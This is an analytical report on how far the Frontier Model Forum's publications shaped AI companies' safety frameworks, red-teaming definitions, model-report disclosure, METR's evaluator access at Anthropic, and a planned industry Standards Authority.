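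Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. The company wanted to close the gap between its own understanding of its systems and that of evaluators, which is close to the opposite of giving them the minimum necessary. Anthropic also wrote that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. It said the arrangement came from a commitment it had made in September, and mentioned a White House accord in which companies had pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

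Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools. Dmytro Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, quoted the publication terms, under which Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

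METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the material could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to publish its main conclusions and a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing and roughly how much it mattered, but they have to take METR's judgment largely on trust.

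Whether METR deserves that trust is in dispute. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. Gyges cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and compares this with the stricter rules for accountants. The essay appeared a month before Anthropic announced the detailed terms. METR's freedom to publish partly answers the criticism, since expelling an assessor that had just criticized it would do a company some harm. But Anthropic can still revoke METR's access. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face adds that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Hugging Face was itself in early talks with Anthropic about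 evaluation work.

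## Whether companies, governments and researchers used the publications

Researchers have used the Forum's publications as a source of definitions, facts and examples. There is much weaker evidence that the publications changed government rules or company conduct. Many of their ideas were already in circulation, so a company that seems to follow the Forum's advice may be following an older source or its own earlier policy.

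A citation is the weakest sign of influence, since it shows only that someone knew about a paper and found it useful. A rule or standard that adopted a paper's content would be stronger evidence, and a change in what a company does would be the strongest. A paper can't have caused any of these if they happened before it came out.

### Who pioneered safety frameworks

The Forum's claim to "a key role in pioneering" safety frameworks doesn't fit the dates well. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework both date from 2023. METR, formerly ARC Evals, wrote an early post on the idea and compared the existing frameworks after the Seoul commitments of May 2024. The Forum's brief on the components of a framework came later, in November 2024, 14 months after Anthropic's policy.

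The Frontier Model Forum acknowledged these sources in its notes, which cite the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic, an AI coding company outside the Forum, as well as both METR publications. The notes also match the five components to particular Seoul commitments. The Forum wrote that the commitment to pause was already "present in all existing safety frameworks", so a company that included one in a later framework may not have got the idea from the brief.

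The Forum's work on safety frameworks mostly codified existing practices, which it took from several companies, gave common names and arranged as a checklist. This was useful because only a handful of companies had published a framework by then, and the other Seoul signatories had about three months left to write one. A company starting from nothing could read one short brief before turning to its rivals' much longer policies. However, METR's earlier comparison served much the same purpose.

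A more generous reading is that the Forum was speaking for its members, who did the pioneering. The four founders set up the Forum two months before Anthropic's policy came out, and their staff may have discussed drafts. But the Forum barely existed as an organisation then, so it probably contributed little to the earliest framework.

The brief was most likely to have influenced Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which published their frameworks after it, in February 2025. They published because of the Seoul deadline, but the brief may have affected how they organised the documents. Meta seems to have influenced the Forum on one important choice. The Forum had called capability thresholds "current best practice", while allowing for alternatives. Meta built its framework around harmful outcomes instead, and the Forum's brief on thresholds, published the same month, described Meta's approach as one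 of the options.

### Two definitions of red teaming

The Forum's first brief, published on 24 October 2023, defined red teaming as a "structured process". On 30 October, a US executive order on AI defined it as a "structured testing effort" to find a system's weaknesses. The definitions overlap, but six days was probably too short for officials to have borrowed from the Forum, and "structured" is too common a word to show that they did.

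Later writers could use either definition. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, quoted the order's definition in full and criticized it as vague. They cited the Forum for remarking on "a lack of clarity" about what the term meant.

Feffer and colleagues also used the brief as a source of facts. They studied six red-teaming exercises, and the Forum's text was one of two or three sources for four of them, those on Bing chat, GPT-4, Gopher and Claude 2. This was useful because companies don't disclose everything they do, and researchers have to work with what is public.

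Feffer and colleagues found that the red-teaming exercises differed in their aims, their testers and the access those testers had. Some testers with little time kept returning to the same kind of weakness because it was easy to exploit. Companies published specific examples of harmful output from only half of the exercises. The researchers argued that offering red teaming as the answer to every regulatory concern "verges on security theater". They proposed their own questions for anyone running an exercise, including two that the Forum's brief had left open: what level of risk is acceptable, and who is responsible for fixing the problems.

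*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) quoted the executive order's definition of red teaming rather than the Forum's, although OpenAI helped found the Forum. Its 47 references include work on red teaming by the other three founders, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and a guide from Japan's AI safety institute, but no Forum publications.

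The omission may have an innocent explanation. OpenAI had used outside red teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, so it had little need to learn how from the brief. The paper was also partly for policymakers, a good reason to use the government's wording. And companies don't cite everything that has shaped their work. Still, the Forum had offered its definition to clear up confusion across the industry, and 13 months later OpenAI, a founding member, published a paper on the same subject without mentioning that definition.

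### Official reports and rules

The member firms can also reach governments without the Forum. The second *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence on AI risks, lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among its industry reviewers, but not the Forum (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Five of the six members could therefore comment directly on an official report. The Forum's absence is only weak evidence that its papers went unused, because the writers could have used them without asking the Forum to review the report.

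Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. They also wrote that a few jurisdictions were starting to turn some risk management practices into legal requirements. A law that makes companies publish a framework would fit the Forum's advice, but that would not be enough to establish that the Forum influenced it, because legislators could have found the same idea in Anthropic's 2023 policy or the Seoul commitments.

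In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), a group of researchers at Oxford and other institutions, suggested a more likely way for the Forum to have influenced official rules. They wrote that several proposals for managing the risks of frontier AI, including the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and guidance on generative AI from the US standards agency NIST, build indirectly on the companies' frameworks and on older risk management standards. If that is right, the Forum may have affected the rules by helping its members write their frameworks, but the companies' policies are the more direct source.

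### The members' own frameworks

The Oxford memo is also a good example of how researchers use the Forum. Ziosi and colleagues cited it for basic facts about what frameworks are for and which parts they have in common, also citing METR on the second point. To judge the frameworks, they instead used international standards such as ISO 31000, a general standard for managing risk.

Their findings still allow a partial check on whether members followed the Forum's advice, because they cover the 2025 frameworks of every member except Amazon. The Forum had described its November 2024 brief as a preliminary consensus among its members, so these companies had at least accepted the advice in principle.

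The brief recommended that a framework explain why the company chose its thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues found that frameworks tended not to do this explicitly. Anthropic gave one of the clearest explanations, saying that it had loosely modeled its safety levels on the US government's levels for handling dangerous biological materials. The brief also recommended describing how the company would decide whether a model had reached a threshold. Several frameworks required senior staff to review these decisions, but they rarely explained what information the staff would consider or how they would compare it with the threshold.

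The frameworks matched the brief better in other respects. They often named the person or group responsible for managing risk, and many had a section on future updates. But the Forum had based its advice partly on the members' existing frameworks, so this agreement is weak evidence that members used the brief. The omissions are more informative because they show that members could endorse a recommendation without carrying it out.

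The most important recommendation was the commitment to pause. Meta's 2025 framework came close to the Forum's advice, since it linked the company's risk thresholds directly to decisions to stop development, withhold a model or release it. Anthropic tied each threshold to safety and security standards that it would have to apply. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had also allowed themselves to adjust their safeguards in response to what competitors did.

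The Frontier Model Forum's brief included no exception for competition. Its wording was loose, but any restrictions on a model were supposed to last until the company had effective safeguards. Three of the Forum's founders nevertheless left themselves an exception for competition. This was a significant departure, because a commitment to pause would be hardest to keep when companies are competing.

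### What three members disclosed about their tests

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives more detailed evidence about what members disclose. It examined three model reports, the documents in which companies describe the safety testing of a new model. The reports, published between April and June 2025, covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They were among the most detailed available at the time, so the sample probably makes the industry's disclosure look better than it was.

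The researchers compared each report's chemical and biological benchmarks with STREAM, a standard that some of them had helped write. STREAM lists what outsiders need to know about a test, such as the number of questions, how the company graded the answers and how well human experts did. For most benchmarks, two analysts separately judged whether the report satisfied each criterion fully, partly or not at all. All three researchers then discussed the disagreements and invited the companies to comment before settling the results.

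Of the 23 criteria in their summary, eight were fully satisfied by at least one report, another eight were only ever partly satisfied, and seven were not satisfied by any report. Each report on its own did considerably worse. Anthropic's report fully or partly satisfied at most 11 of 23 applicable criteria for any one benchmark, and Google DeepMind's at most 5 of 19. OpenAI's satisfied 11 of 20 for one benchmark and 8 of 22 for another.

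The missing details can change what a reader concludes. All three companies used versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, the benchmark that the Forum-backed AI Safety Fund supported. OpenAI used a multiple-choice version with one correct answer per question, on which o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which built the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required them to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report could easily have thought that o3 was no better than o1 at virology. OpenAI couldn't have followed SecureBio's recommended method, which came out after OpenAI's report, but it could have warned readers that the easier version might hide an improvement.

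The use of the virology test is probably the best evidence in the study that the Forum's wider work reached its members, though it is evidence about the fund rather than the briefs.

In July 2024 the Forum suggested that developers publish some of a test's questions and keep the rest hidden. Reed and colleagues found no example questions in any of the three reports, although all three companies belonged to the Forum. Anthropic's report, for instance, referred to a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Without an example, readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested simple recall or the ability to plan and solve problems.

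The three companies apparently didn't apply the Forum's advice in biology, even though it let them choose which questions to publish. Secrecy is easier to defend in biology than in most fields, but OpenAI had published redacted examples in 2024 that showed readers what a question looked like without giving away the dangerous part.

The Forum's April 2025 report on capability assessments advised developers to account for statistical uncertainty, and the evidence that they did so is mixed. Google DeepMind gave labeled confidence intervals for the virology test in its June report, while Anthropic had given none in May. Google DeepMind left out the human experts' scores, which the other two companies had included for that test. Reed and colleagues cited the same Forum report in explaining that a score below the experts' level can help rule out danger. They added expert scores to Google DeepMind's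 results and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test.

The study doesn't show whether the Forum has made its members more open. STREAM came out after all three reports, so the companies didn't break a promise by missing its criteria. It also differs from the Forum's own March 2025 brief on reporting biological tests, which the study didn't use to score the reports. To isolate the Forum's effect, researchers would need reports by members and non-members from before and after the Forum gave its advice. Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed over time, but three reports from a single spring can't show why.

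### The planned Standards Authority

On 15 September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google, also founders of the Forum, to create a separate standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who in July had called for a US organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before their release. He expected industry to provide most of the money. The planned body is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory body that oversees American brokers.

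According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the companies hoped to launch the new body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Li Jia's (2026) summary of that report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the body would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, certify auditors and clarify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments.

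There is an overlap with the Frontier Model Forum, which offered in 2024 to help turn the Seoul commitments into practice and published a brief on incident reporting in 2026. But a company could reasonably want both kinds of organisation, because the Forum describes its job as identifying best practices and helping to "support standards development", which is different from setting standards and testing models against them. The overlap doesn't necessarily mean that the founders consider the Forum a failure.

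Politics also affected the plan. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies first wanted a body with federal oversight, but that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Li added that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

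The Forum's membership may be another reason for creating a new body. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Meta appoints one of the Forum's six directors, so the other companies might have struggled to give the Forum such powers even if they had wanted to. Li reported that Meta and many open-source model developers were not expected to be in the first round of assessments, though the new body's standards could later apply to them.

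The plan suggests that three founders now see a need for more than published descriptions of good practice. After three years of Forum papers, they still wanted somebody to specify how companies should carry out their commitments. A new organisation may not solve that problem. One skeptic who had worked with the Forum, quoted anonymously in Li's summary, said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating another institution. The Straits Times reported that the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. By late September the companies hadn't explained how the authority would enforce its standards.

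If the authority gets enforcement powers, it could give some of the Forum's papers more influence than they have had so far. The rules for counting training compute would be a natural first choice because they are already fairly exact.
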